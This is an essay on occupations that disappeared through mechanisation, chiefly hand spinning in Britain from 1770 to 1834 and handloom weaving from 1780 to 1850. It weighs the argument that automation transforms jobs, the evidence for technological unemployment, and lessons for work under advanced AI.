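# Occupations That Disappeared, and What They Suggest About Human Work Under Advanced AI

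## How an occupation can disappear, and the argument that jobs change instead

An occupation is a set of tasks that employers and workers treat as one job and that a census would list under a single name, such as weaver, telephone operator or accountant. A task is one piece of that work, such as connecting a call or sewing the upper of a boot. Since about 1770, machines have taken over tasks in nearly every trade, beginning with the British textile industry. Most occupations survived, though the work changed, sometimes beyond recognition. A few disappeared, including hand spinning, which was once among the largest sources of work in Britain, and switchboard operation, which American telephone companies once relied on to connect calls.

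Economists have long disagreed about how much such cases matter. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in 1803 that machines temporarily harm the workers they replace but bring lasting benefits to the community, and many economists still hold some version of that view. Artificial intelligence has made them less sure. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites a poll in which 35 to 40 per cent of leading economists agreed that AI would raise long-term unemployment.

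### Four ways for an occupation to end

The clearest way an occupation can disappear is complete automation, in which machines take over every task and employers no longer need anyone to do the job. Elevator operators are the usual example. They drove the car, stopped it level with the floor and opened the doors, until automatic controls did all of this and passengers only had to press a button. Partial automation, in which machines take over some of an occupation's tasks and people keep the rest, is far more common.

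An occupation can also end because nobody wants its product. Americans gradually stopped living in boardinghouses, and the keepers went out of business without any machine taking over their work. Telegraph operators are a mixed case, because new technology ended their occupation, but by giving customers something they preferred to a telegram.

Sometimes the work continues, but customers do it themselves. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) gives the example of airline kiosks, where travellers do what a ticket agent used to do. This does not necessarily save labour. Travellers may well take longer than the agent did, but the airline does not pay for their time.

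Finally, an occupation may disappear only from official records. Statistical offices rename occupations and merge small ones into larger categories, so a trade can drop out of the tables while people still work in it. An "airline stewardess" in 1970 did much the same job as a "flight attendant" does today.

The number of occupations counted as lost to technology depends largely on how one classifies the cause of each disappearance. Bessen traced the occupations in the 1950 American census forward to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance mainly to automation. His count includes only cases where machines took over a whole job, so it leaves out telegraph operators, who also lost their living to a new technology.

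### The transformation argument

According to the transformation argument, automation changes jobs and creates new ones, so it rarely makes workers as a group redundant. The argument has three steps: most automation is partial, people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, and new tasks appear.

The best supported reason to expect jobs to change rather than disappear is that most automation is partial. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, give this as a main reason why machinery did not impoverish workers as the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, had feared. The machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited range of human tasks, and they increased demand for others. Factories needed mechanics to repair the machines, supervisors to oversee the work and accountants to manage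 firms larger than anyone had run before.

Workers can still lose their jobs when only part of their work is automated. If each weaver can make twice as much cloth, the mill needs half as many weavers for the same output. Whether the number of weaving jobs grows or shrinks depends on how much more cloth people buy when it gets cheaper.

Suppose that the labour needed for one unit of output falls to a fraction *a* of what it was, and that the price falls in the same proportion. The demand elasticity *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* is constant, sales are *a*^(−*e*) times their old level. Employment is sales multiplied by labour per unit, so the new employment is the old employment multiplied by

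*a*^(−*e*) × *a* = *a*^(1−*e*).

Suppose a machine halves the labour needed per unit. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment rises by 41 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls by 29 per cent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same. The same machine can therefore raise or lower employment in a trade, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

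Both have happened within the same industries. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives rough estimates of the elasticity for three products at an early and a late date. The last column below shows the formula's result for a 10 per cent cut in labour per unit.

| Product | Year | Demand elasticity | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +13% |
| Cotton cloth | 1995 | 0.02 | −10% |
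| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +30% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −8% |
| Motor vehicles | 1910 | 6.77 | +84% |
| Motor vehicles | 2007 | 0.15 | −9% |

Bessen attributes this large fall in elasticity to the different uses people have for a product. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, who will pay a high price for it, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses aren't worth the price, and each price cut makes many more of them worthwhile. Once cloth is very cheap, people already have all the clothes and curtains they want, and a further cut hardly increases sales. So employment in an industry tends to rise for decades and then fall, even if the machines improve at a steady rate. American mills weaving broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts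 for some of that loss.

The formula favours the transformation argument in one respect, by assuming that the whole saving in labour reaches the customer as a lower price. In 1940 the economist Hans Staehle separated the steps involved: how far the machine cuts labour, how far that cuts production costs, how far lower costs cut prices, and how far demand responds. A weak effect at any step means fewer jobs. If wages are only half the cost of a product, halving the labour lowers the price by 25 per cent at most, and by less if the machine is expensive. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 25 per cent price cut raises sales by 54 per cent, and employment falls by 23 per cent, whereas it rose by 41 per cent in the earlier example.

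*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a further condition, which concerns the people who keep the remaining tasks. The paper starts from the Jevons paradox, William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a fuel more efficiently can raise total consumption of it.

The same can happen to labour, but only if demand for the occupation's output is elastic and machines cannot easily do the tasks that people still do. If machines can easily do those tasks, employers meet the extra demand with more machines.

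If machines take over every task in an occupation, its jobs disappear whatever the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity above 1, *a*^(1−*e*) grows without bound as *a* approaches zero, but actual employment does not, because machines, energy and materials still cost something. The price stops falling at some point, so sales stay finite, and any finite amount of sales multiplied by zero labour per unit gives zero jobs. This is why the difference between nearly complete and complete automation matters so much. By Bessen's account, machines took over more than 98 per cent of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, and the number of weaving jobs rose, which was possible because people still did the remaining work.

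The last step is the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines, an effect economists call reinstatement. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers and telegraph operators, occupations that nobody in their grandparents' day could have foreseen. Telegraph operators have since disappeared too. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites census evidence that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but this does not show whether the pattern would continue if machines could do the new tasks too. Even if new work appears in the long run, it may not appear in the towns that lost jobs. The same paper cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages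 by 0.42 per cent in the places that adopted them.

People who lose their wages to automation also buy less, so the firms that sold to them lose customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this as a cost that each automating firm imposes on the others, and finds that bargaining between a firm and its own workers cannot remove it, because the harm falls on other firms. The result comes from a model, not from data, but it matters for the transformation argument, which relies on people having the money to buy the cheaper output.

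### What a machine does to the wage of someone who keeps the job

A job can survive and still pay less because a machine could do it. A worker's outside option is the best they can get elsewhere if the job ends or they refuse it. Bargaining power is the ability to get more than that, and it depends on what the employer loses if the worker leaves, which is less when a machine could do the work.

Suppose a worker is worth $40 an hour to an employer and could earn $20 elsewhere. Any wage between $20 and $40 leaves both better off than if they parted. If they split the difference, the wage is $30.

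Suppose a machine becomes available that does the same work for $24 an hour. If the worker walks out, the employer can rent the machine, so $24 is the most the employer will pay. That is $4 more than the worker's outside option of $20, and splitting the difference evenly gives a wage of $22. The wage has fallen by more than a quarter, even though the worker is as productive as before and the employer hasn't rented the machine. If machines take over other jobs as well, and the outside option falls to $12, the gap is $12 and the wage is $18. If the machine's cost then drops below $12, no wage suits both sides and the job ends.

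Leduc and Liu (2024) build the threat of automation into a model of the business cycle, in which it holds wages down when the economy expands. In an earlier version, *Robots or Workers?*, they also note an opposing effect. Firms that can fall back on a robot open more vacancies because they have more to gain from each one.

There is some evidence that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position in practice as well as in models. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found that American workers in jobs that are easier to automate earn less because of it, even where employers have not adopted the technology, and that the effect is stronger where more workers belong to unions. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found that exposure to robots increased German employers' power over routine workers, but in parts of East Germany where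 unions are weak. These findings may be compatible, since a strong union may have won wages well above what its members could get elsewhere, which leaves them more to lose, while a weak union may be unable to resist the threat. Neither study settles whether this explains the difference.

### Incumbents, entrants and where they go

Who holds the jobs matters as much as how many there are. Incumbents are the people already working in an occupation when the machine arrives, and entrants are the young people who would have joined it if it had survived. An occupation can shrink to almost nothing without any dismissals if nobody replaces the people who retire.

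The economic historian Hillary Vipond found that mechanisation in English bootmaking removed 152,000 artisanal jobs and created 144,000 others (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 2026). She also found that existing workers rarely lost their jobs, while young men stopped entering the old trade. American telephone operators fared worse, as automatic switching pushed many of them out of paid work or into worse-paid jobs. In both cases, comparing the number of jobs before and after would not show what happened to the workers.

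Absorption means that other jobs take in displaced workers or people who would otherwise have entered the occupation. For someone already in the occupation, the best outcome is usually another job at the same firm, where the employer knows them and some of their old skills may still be useful. Failing that, they may switch to another trade, often at lower pay because they start as beginners. Others move away, as many British workers did after 1840 when they emigrated to North America. Some leave paid work altogether, for the household, poor relief or a pension.

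Displaced workers who leave the labour force are easy to miss, because the usual international definition of unemployment includes only people who are looking for work. A woman who gives up the search and keeps house, or an older man who takes a pension early, is no longer counted as unemployed, even though both lost their jobs to machines. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague wrote that "age and death" would in time remove the surplus of older workers.

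### Technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than other work appears. The American economist Sumner Slichter probably coined the term in 1928. John Maynard Keynes made it famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he described labour-saving methods as "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought this was temporary and expected that within a century people would need to work perhaps fifteen hours a week.

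Writers disagree about how often technological unemployment has occurred, partly because they define it differently. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, read 153 articles from leading economics journals that use the term and found that most define it briefly and imprecisely, if at all. Some writers mean that workers in one occupation lost their jobs, while others mean that a whole country's unemployment rate rose. If a thousand typesetters are out of work for two years while the national rate does not move, that counts as technological unemployment under the first definition but not the second. Writers also disagree about how long the joblessness must last.

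The other difficulty is that there are few usable records of who did what work before the middle of the nineteenth century, and no national unemployment figures. Where figures exist, it is hard to separate the effect of machines from that of a slump. During the Depression of the 1930s, Clague partly blamed machines for the lack of work, while Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote that they had little to do with unemployment.

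Mokyr and colleagues conclude that technological unemployment did not occur on a large scale during the Industrial Revolution. They grant that factories wiped out handloom weavers and frame knitters quite quickly after 1815, and that the process was painful. They regard it as mostly a problem for a single generation, though a generation is the whole working life of someone already in the trade.

The economic historian Ben Schneider rejects the optimists' conclusion. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* partly attributes their view to missing statistics, because the largest group of workers replaced by machines was women, who spun at home between other jobs and left few records of employment. Schneider instead used more than 200 descriptive sources, including parishes' answers to a government inquiry in 1834, and found women short of work decades after the spinning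 machines arrived.

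## 1770–1834: the end of hand spinning in Britain

The women in Schneider's study made yarn at home. A spinner turned a wheel and drew out wool, cotton or flax with her fingers while the wheel twisted the fibres into thread. Some women still spun with the older distaff and drop spindle, which they could use while walking. Until the 1760s, weavers got nearly all their yarn from women and children who spun by hand.

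Usually a merchant supplied the fibre, collected the yarn and paid the spinner for what she had made. *Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) compares this to a zero-hours contract, because a spinner had work only when a merchant gave her fibre. Getting started cost very little: a pamphlet of about 1794, extracted in the Modern History Sourcebook as *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, priced a wheel at two shillings and a reel for winding the yarn at three. Its author reckoned that a labourer's wife and four children could earn six or seven shillings a week between them. Children began at five, and people could carry on into old age.

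The great advantage of spinning was that a woman could stop and start. She could leave the wheel to light the fire or nurse a child, or for weeks when farmers wanted her for the harvest, and go back to it in winter, when there might be no other paid work. An observer in Huntingdonshire wrote in 1793 that women there always preferred outdoor work once the season came.

Hand spinning paid poorly. The economic historian William Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, repeats a 1788 calculation that a spinner walked thirty-three miles, stepping back and forth to her wheel, to earn less than three shillings. Poor families still relied on the money. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, estimates that spinning could bring in over 30 per cent of a poorer household's income. So many women spun that "spinster" came to mean an unmarried woman, according to Campop (2025),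 a site run by Cambridge population historians.

### How many people spun

Muldrew estimates that over one million women and children spun by the middle of the eighteenth century. *Alice Clark 100 Reading Group* (2019), a post on the historians' blog Many Headed Monster, cites another Muldrew estimate that nearly 75 per cent of all women over fourteen spun in the later part of the century.

Humphries and Schneider estimated from the amount of fibre Britain processed that spinning it would have taken more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Most spinners did not work full time, so the number of people who spun must have been higher. In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (2021), they say that perhaps 20 per cent of all women and children spun for at least part of the year. Schneider's 2026 figure for Britain around 1770 is about 700,000 spinners,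 or 8 per cent of the population.

These estimates depend heavily on how much yarn one woman could make in a day. If historians set that amount too low, they count too many spinners. Spinners' output and pay are also in dispute because they bear on why spinning machines appeared first in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that spinners' rising earnings explain this, but Humphries and Schneider (2019) contest his argument in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. Even by the lowest of these estimates, hand spinning was the largest manufacturing job in the country, and Schneider thinks that only farming employed more people.

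### From 50,000 hours to 300

Three machines changed spinning within about fifteen years. The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once. The spinning frame ran on water power, and later on steam. Samuel Crompton's mule, introduced around 1780, made finer yarn than the earlier machines. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives the hours of labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton at each stage.

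| Date | Method | Hours per 100 lb of cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1700s | Hand spinning | over 50,000 |
| 1780 | Crompton's mule | 2,000 |
| About 1790 | Mule with 100 spindles | 1,000 |
| About 1795 | Power-assisted mule | 300 |

A woman working twelve hours a day, six days a week, would have needed more than thirteen years to spin 100 pounds of cotton by hand. With a power-assisted mule, the same amount took little more than four weeks of labour. To keep total hours of work unchanged, sales of cotton yarn would have had to grow about 167-fold. Cotton sales did grow enormously over the following decades, but Humphries and Schneider note that the short-run rise in demand for yarn was limited.

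Machines had in one sense automated only part of spinning, since people still tended the spinning mules. But the hand spinner's occupation disappeared, because factory spinning was a different job, in a different place, usually done by other people.

Not everyone saw the first machines as a threat. In a 1783 account reproduced in *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry*, Ogden described country people using small jennies with twelve spindles. Adults found the posture awkward, but children aged nine to twelve worked the jennies easily and brought money into large families. Cotton spinners told Parliament in 1780 that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the rich owned the large patent machines in factories.

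Wool and flax were harder to mechanise than cotton and followed later. The 1794 pamphleteer visited a wool mill where a girl of about fourteen turned a wheel that worked fifty bobbins, and judged that she did the work of at least a hundred hand spinners. By this estimate, twenty such girls replaced 2,000 women and children. The estimate is a guess by someone who disliked the mills, but it is similar to Schneider's statement that output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

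Workers destroyed some of the machines in the 1770s. In 1780 a booklet proposed a tax on spinning machines because they were replacing workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Pamphleteers argued on both sides that year. *Labour disputes in the early days of the industrial revolution* (1972) reprints one pamphlet on the case of the poor cotton spinners in Lancashire and another on the usefulness of machines that shorten labour. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire, but the government refused to restrict the machines or to support the people they had put out of work. Humphries and Schneider attribute the refusal partly to cheap yarn raising the earnings of weavers, who were mostly men.

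### What Schneider found

Schneider's study, published in the history journal *Past & Present* in 2026, relies on descriptions of whether women in a given place had work, and what kind. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from the 200 or more sources. Three surveys provide most of the evidence.

Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and published what he and his correspondents saw. Women could find work almost everywhere, and his accounts mention spinning in more than half of the places for which they give information. Frederick Eden's large 1797 study of the condition of the poor covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little work for women or just seasonal work.

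The Poor Law Commission of 1834, which was reviewing parish relief, asked local officials whether women and children in their parish could find work. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent said the work was seasonal, and some of these are also counted in the 34 per cent. Several officials blamed the loss of spinning, although the commission had not asked about it.

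Schneider also compared the two dates using only parishes that Young had described and that replied in 1834. Around 1770, women had work in all of these parishes, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. Over 40 per cent of them had spinning. By 1834 none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 per cent reported seasonal work. This comparison is stronger than the national one because the change cannot be due to the commission hearing from poorer parts of the country than Young had visited.

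Schneider then asked how many jobs the new technology had created. In the 1851 census, textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the British population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Hand spinning had employed 8 per cent, nearly all of them women and children. By this arithmetic, about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other work. The two figures are eighty years apart, so they cannot describe what happened to particular people, but they do measure how much less paid work the factories offered women than hand spinning had.

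Some of the displaced women went to work in the fields. The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution* quotes Schneider's conclusion that many could find only "seasonal and insecure employment in agriculture". The 1794 pamphleteer pointed out that women who were pregnant or nursing were often unfit for field work but could have spun.

The factories paid about twice what hand spinners had earned, but few spinners could get to them. The early mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and south-western Lancashire, far from most of the women who had lost work. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a family that moved there might find no job for the father. Many owners therefore took on pauper apprentices, orphans whom they could bring in without a family.

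### Whether weaving took in the spinners

Many historians have given a happier account. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that workers who lost their place to spinning machinery were "soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", mainly in weaving, and that this was why the riots stopped after 1779. Acemoglu and Johnson partly agree. They say that cheap yarn created well-paid handloom work, which people could learn easily and do at home with little money, and that many former spinners took it up.

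But Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, written before the Hammonds' work, called the failure of spinning "a more widely diffused and serious evil" than the distress of the weavers.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different places and years. The Hammonds were writing about cotton workers, whose trade was growing fastest in Lancashire, where yarn from the mills went to nearby looms. A wife or daughter who lost her spinning work might join in the weaving, or the family might live on the weaver's higher pay. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, found reports from the 1790s of women and children who no longer needed to spin because weaving paid so well. At Kendal, in the north-west, complaints about machine spinning soon died down.

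In Cornwall, hand spinners were clearly losing work to the jennies by 1795, partly because wool merchants had stopped sending wool out to the countryside and were having it spun by machine close to home. At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, the less skilled spinners were losing their work, while the better ones had to spin finer thread for the same money. In East Anglia, the woollen industry itself was leaving for Yorkshire. A spinner in a Suffolk village had no new looms nearby to work on, and she was unlikely to move to Lancashire if her husband worked on a farm.

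Even in the weaving districts, former spinners had to compete with farm labourers for the new weaving jobs. Weaving paid so well for a time that great numbers of labourers left farm work for it, according to a contemporary quoted in Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*. Weaving also probably could not have employed all the former spinners. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, cites an estimate of 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in cotton. Even if all of them had once been spinners, they would account for little more than a third of the 700,000.

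Eden saw few signs of trouble in 1797, at the height of the weaving boom, when much wool was still spun by hand. Women who had moved from spinning to weaving lost that work too when power looms spread after 1815. The Hammonds' account therefore fits cotton families in the north-west until about 1800, but not the farming counties of the south and east, or Britain as a whole by the 1830s.

### How far the 1834 returns can be trusted

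Schneider's percentages are shares of parishes. A parish that reported "little work" might have had ten women looking for it or two hundred, so nobody can convert the 34 per cent of parishes into an unemployment rate. Schneider acknowledges that the sources cannot show exactly how many women lost their work and stayed unemployed.

The people who filled in the returns also had reasons to slant their answers. They administered parish relief, or paid for it through local taxes, and they knew that the government was about to change the system. An official whose parish spent heavily on the poor could excuse the expense by reporting that there was no work, while one who thought the poor were idle had a reason to report the opposite. It is hard to see why either motive would lead officials to mention spinning when nobody had asked, but memory might. Humphries and Schneider describe the remarks as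 nostalgic, and people in a hard year may remember the past as better than it was.

A harder problem is that demand for labour on arable farms was falling over the same period, and in 1830 rural labourers rioted and broke threshing machines. The introduction to Ivy Pinchbeck's *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850* describes how enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had also taken away grazing, garden plots and firewood that women used to support their families. This left them needing day work on farms, which was often scarce. So a parish might have reported a shortage of women's work in 1834 even if the spinning machines had never been invented.

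Young recorded spinning in a little over 40 per cent of the matched parishes, but by 1834 half of them were short of work. Either Young missed some spinning, which is likely enough for work that women did indoors in winter, or some parishes became short of work for other reasons. Checking whether parishes where Young found spinning were more often short of work in 1834 than those where he found none could separate these explanations.

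The two causes also worked together. Before 1770, women who lost farm work for a season could go back to spinning. When farming declined after the Napoleonic Wars, they could not, because no merchant would pay them for hand-spun yarn. The farming slump can explain why women lost work in the fields, but not why they had nothing to replace it. The officials' unprompted remarks are good evidence on that second point.

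War similarly complicates the earlier period. In the 1790s, fighting in Europe cut off wool from Germany and Spain and closed export markets, and spinners' pay in the old wool districts fell to fourpence a day, from sevenpence or eightpence forty years earlier. Cunningham thought that jennies would have replaced the wheel eventually, and that the wool shortage only hastened it. If he was right, the war partly explains the low pay of the 1790s, but not the complete absence of spinning from the matched parishes in 1834, nearly twenty years after the peace.

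### Mokyr's doubts

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known sceptic about large-scale technological unemployment. In a 2015 paper, he and his colleagues argue that the complaints of the time do not fit such unemployment. Working-class leaders complained about long hours in the mills and filthy industrial towns, which suggests that there was too much work, and of a bad kind. Mokyr and his colleagues also argue that historians have exaggerated the role of machines in the great riots. For example, the labourers who broke threshing machines from 1830 to 1832 were also angry about cheap Irish labour.

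This point is fair for mill workers and rioters, but few hand spinners were either by then. Women in Suffolk could be out of work while Manchester mill workers worked long hours. Working-class leaders were mostly men with trades, and nobody organised the labourers' wives who could no longer earn a few shillings in winter.

In the 2020 paper, the victims are again the handloom weavers and framework knitters, and spinning appears mainly as the mechanised trade whose cheap yarn brought so many people into weaving. Mokyr also argues that unemployment is less of a danger when demand for a trade falls slowly. Hand spinning doesn't fit that rule well, because it took about half a century to disappear across the country, far longer than it took in cotton, and Schneider still finds women without work at the end. A slow decline helps if young people can enter other trades instead, but many spinners'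 daughters had no other trade to enter.

### Whether women chose to stop

Another explanation for why fewer women worked for pay is that they no longer wanted to. Some economists argue that as men's wages rose, families could afford to have the wife at home and chose to. On this view, a woman who stopped spinning was not unemployed but had more time for her household.

Humphries and Schneider reply that the dates are wrong, because women lost their spinning before men's earnings rose by much. Figures that Mokyr and colleagues cite support this. By one estimate, real wages in Britain barely rose before 1815, and by the mid-1850s they were less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s. Spending on poor relief also soared, and contemporaries widely blamed the loss of spinning for part of the increase. Families that had chosen to live on one wage would not have needed more help from the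 parish. Widows had no male wage to fall back on, and the 1794 pamphleteer expected that a widow who had once kept herself and her children by spinning would now end up in the workhouse.

Some women probably did choose to stop. Those in weaving families could afford to during the boom, and the women of Huntingdonshire already preferred field work in season. But preferring harvest work in August doesn't mean they wanted no work in January. Some officials also reported in the 1834 returns that no work was available, which is evidence of a shortage of work rather than of women's preferences.

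Humphries and Schneider argue that the disappearance of hand spinning made wives dependent on their husbands' wages, and that working people came to treat this arrangement as an ideal. Schneider thinks this change is likely to be an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Many other things affected women's work over those 150 years, including the rules of trade unions and employers, so it is uncertain how much of the delay the spinning machines caused.

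## 1780–1850: handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Machine-spun yarn took work from women who spun by hand but created work for weavers, most of whom were men. A handloom weaver usually worked in his own cottage. He stretched lengthwise threads, called the warp, on a wooden loom and threw a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread back and forth between them. As in spinning, a merchant supplied the materials and paid by the piece. In *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*, the local historian Bill Turner describes the typical weaver of East Lancashire as an independent artisan who owned or rented his loom, set his own hours and sometimes worked a small farm.

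Plain cotton weaving was easy to learn and cost little to start. An 1828 account in the Modern History Sourcebook describes families switching from wool and linen to cotton once machine-spun yarn became plentiful. They knocked windows through the walls of barns and cart-houses to turn them into loom-shops, and people built new weavers' cottages when the outbuildings ran out.

Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce estimates of the number of cotton weavers that the statistician George Henry Wood published in 1910, along with counts of power looms from the period. A dash means there is no figure.

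| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – |

Pay rose as well. When Arthur Young visited Manchester in 1768, a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates later earnings by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the merchant's costs and income from the price of a piece of cloth, then multiplying by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. By this method, weavers did well around 1780, slipped back to a labourer's pay by the late 1780s, and then earned more than labourers for about twenty years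 from the late 1790s, at times two or three times as much.

### Why a slow power loom was worth building

Allen argues that this high pay motivated inventors to replace the weavers. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing of machinery, built a power loom after a holiday in 1784. He reasoned that if a mechanical figure could play the dulcimer, a machine could weave calico. His first loom took two men to work, and he spent about £30,000 on improvements without ever making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport began working on power looms in 1795 and in 1803 patented the design that became the first commercially successful one.

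Horrocks's loom was much slower than a good hand weaver, who made about 100 picks, or passes of the shuttle, a minute while the shuttle was moving. He spent about 35 per cent of his time setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so his effective speed over the working day was about 65 picks a minute. The effective speed of Horrocks's loom was 35. Later designs reached about 76 after 1822, 100 by 1836, 130 after 1842 and 200 by 1860.

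The slow power loom could compete partly because a mill ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, while Allen assumes that a hand weaver worked nine and a half hours a day, five days a week. Mill owners also hired women, who earned less than hand weavers. The third advantage was a dressing machine, which Thomas Johnson of Stockport patented in 1803. It coated the warp with flour paste before the warp went on the loom, whereas hand weavers had to stop weaving to do this. With the machine, one weaver and an assistant could mind two power looms.

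To find out how fast a power loom had to be to pay, Allen models a mill with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine, which cost about £4,500 to build. The rate of return is the value of *r* that solves

*K* = Σ (*pq* − *c*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*, summed over years *t* = 1 to 10,

where *K* is the cost of the mill, *p* the price of a piece of cloth, *q* the number of pieces it makes in a year and *c* its yearly running costs. A faster loom raises *q* while the weavers' wages stay the same. The hand weavers' pay matters because most cloth still came from them, so its price had to cover what they earned.

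Investors in the industry expected a return of 10 to 15 per cent. At the average prices of 1800 to 1814, and with a dressing machine, the model mill earned 10 per cent if its looms ran at 36 picks a minute and 15 per cent at 38. Mills began using Horrocks's loom when it ran at 35 picks a minute, so the model comes close to the real threshold. At 30 picks the return would have been minus 11 per cent.

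Allen then repeats the calculation as if hand weavers had gone on earning a building labourer's wage. A piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279. The yarn in it cost about 189 pence, so the amount left for weaving, coal, machinery and profit would have fallen by a third, from 90 pence to 60. At that price a loom would have needed to run at about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing, and Allen thinks looms did not reach that speed until 1822. Someone would have had to pay for two more decades of development before earning anything back, and he concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the weavers' years of high wages.

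He finds support in Ulster, where linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although cotton power looms could weave linen with minor changes. Wages there were too low for the machines to be profitable. After the Famine killed or drove out much of the population, wages rose in the 1850s and manufacturers began to install power looms. This is good evidence that cheap labour delays the use of an existing machine, but weaker evidence about invention, because nobody in Ulster had to invent anything.

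### How far pay fell, and when

By Wood's figures, a handloom weaver earned 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830 (a shilling was 12 pence, written 12d). Cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings a week throughout 1806–20. Acemoglu and Johnson find that hand weavers' real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices, more than halved over the same years. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy, and the average of the four fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

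These figures are imperfect because merchants paid by the piece, so earnings varied with each weaver's speed and hours. The 1835 committee also met because weavers were petitioning for help, which gave witnesses a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that observers with no sympathy for the weavers also reported the fall. Weavers probably worked longer hours to make up for lower rates, so pay per hour may have fallen even further.

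The power loom cannot have caused much of the early fall in hand weavers' pay. Using Allen's figures for hours, a power loom running at 65 picks for 78 hours a week did the work of about 1.6 hand weavers. The 2,400 looms of 1813 therefore replaced at most 4,000 hand weavers, or 2 per cent of the trade, and the looms of 1820 replaced less than 10 per cent. Yet piece rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling soon after 1800. Average pay across the cotton industry was 12s 6d in 1815, and since factory workers earned about 10s, hand weavers must have earned about 13s 9d. So roughly half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, likewise says that machinery did not cause the distress behind a great weavers' strike in 1813, because the power loom was still in its infancy.

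Crowding better explains the fall in pay. The number of hand weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed, as happens when people enter a trade faster than demand for its product grows. Good wages attracted new weavers, and nothing about the work kept them out. After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, soldiers and sailors who came home needing work made matters worse. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 24 in 1817.

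After 1820 the power loom mattered much more. Even if they ran only at 1822 speeds, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of about 190,000 hand weavers. Earlier slumps in weaving had ended when trade picked up, but now mills could supply the extra cloth. By 1833 the family near Colne could earn only 12 shillings, and more than 4 of those went on rent and loom repairs.

### What became of the weavers

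Few weavers were out of work in the ordinary sense. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, summarises a petition from the Lancashire township of Padiham that the MP John Fielden presented in 1833. It reported on visits to 246 families. All but four of the people able to work were fully employed, but wages came to about 1s 9d a head per week, and rent, fuel, light and loom repairs took 6d of that. An unemployment count would have missed almost all of this hardship.

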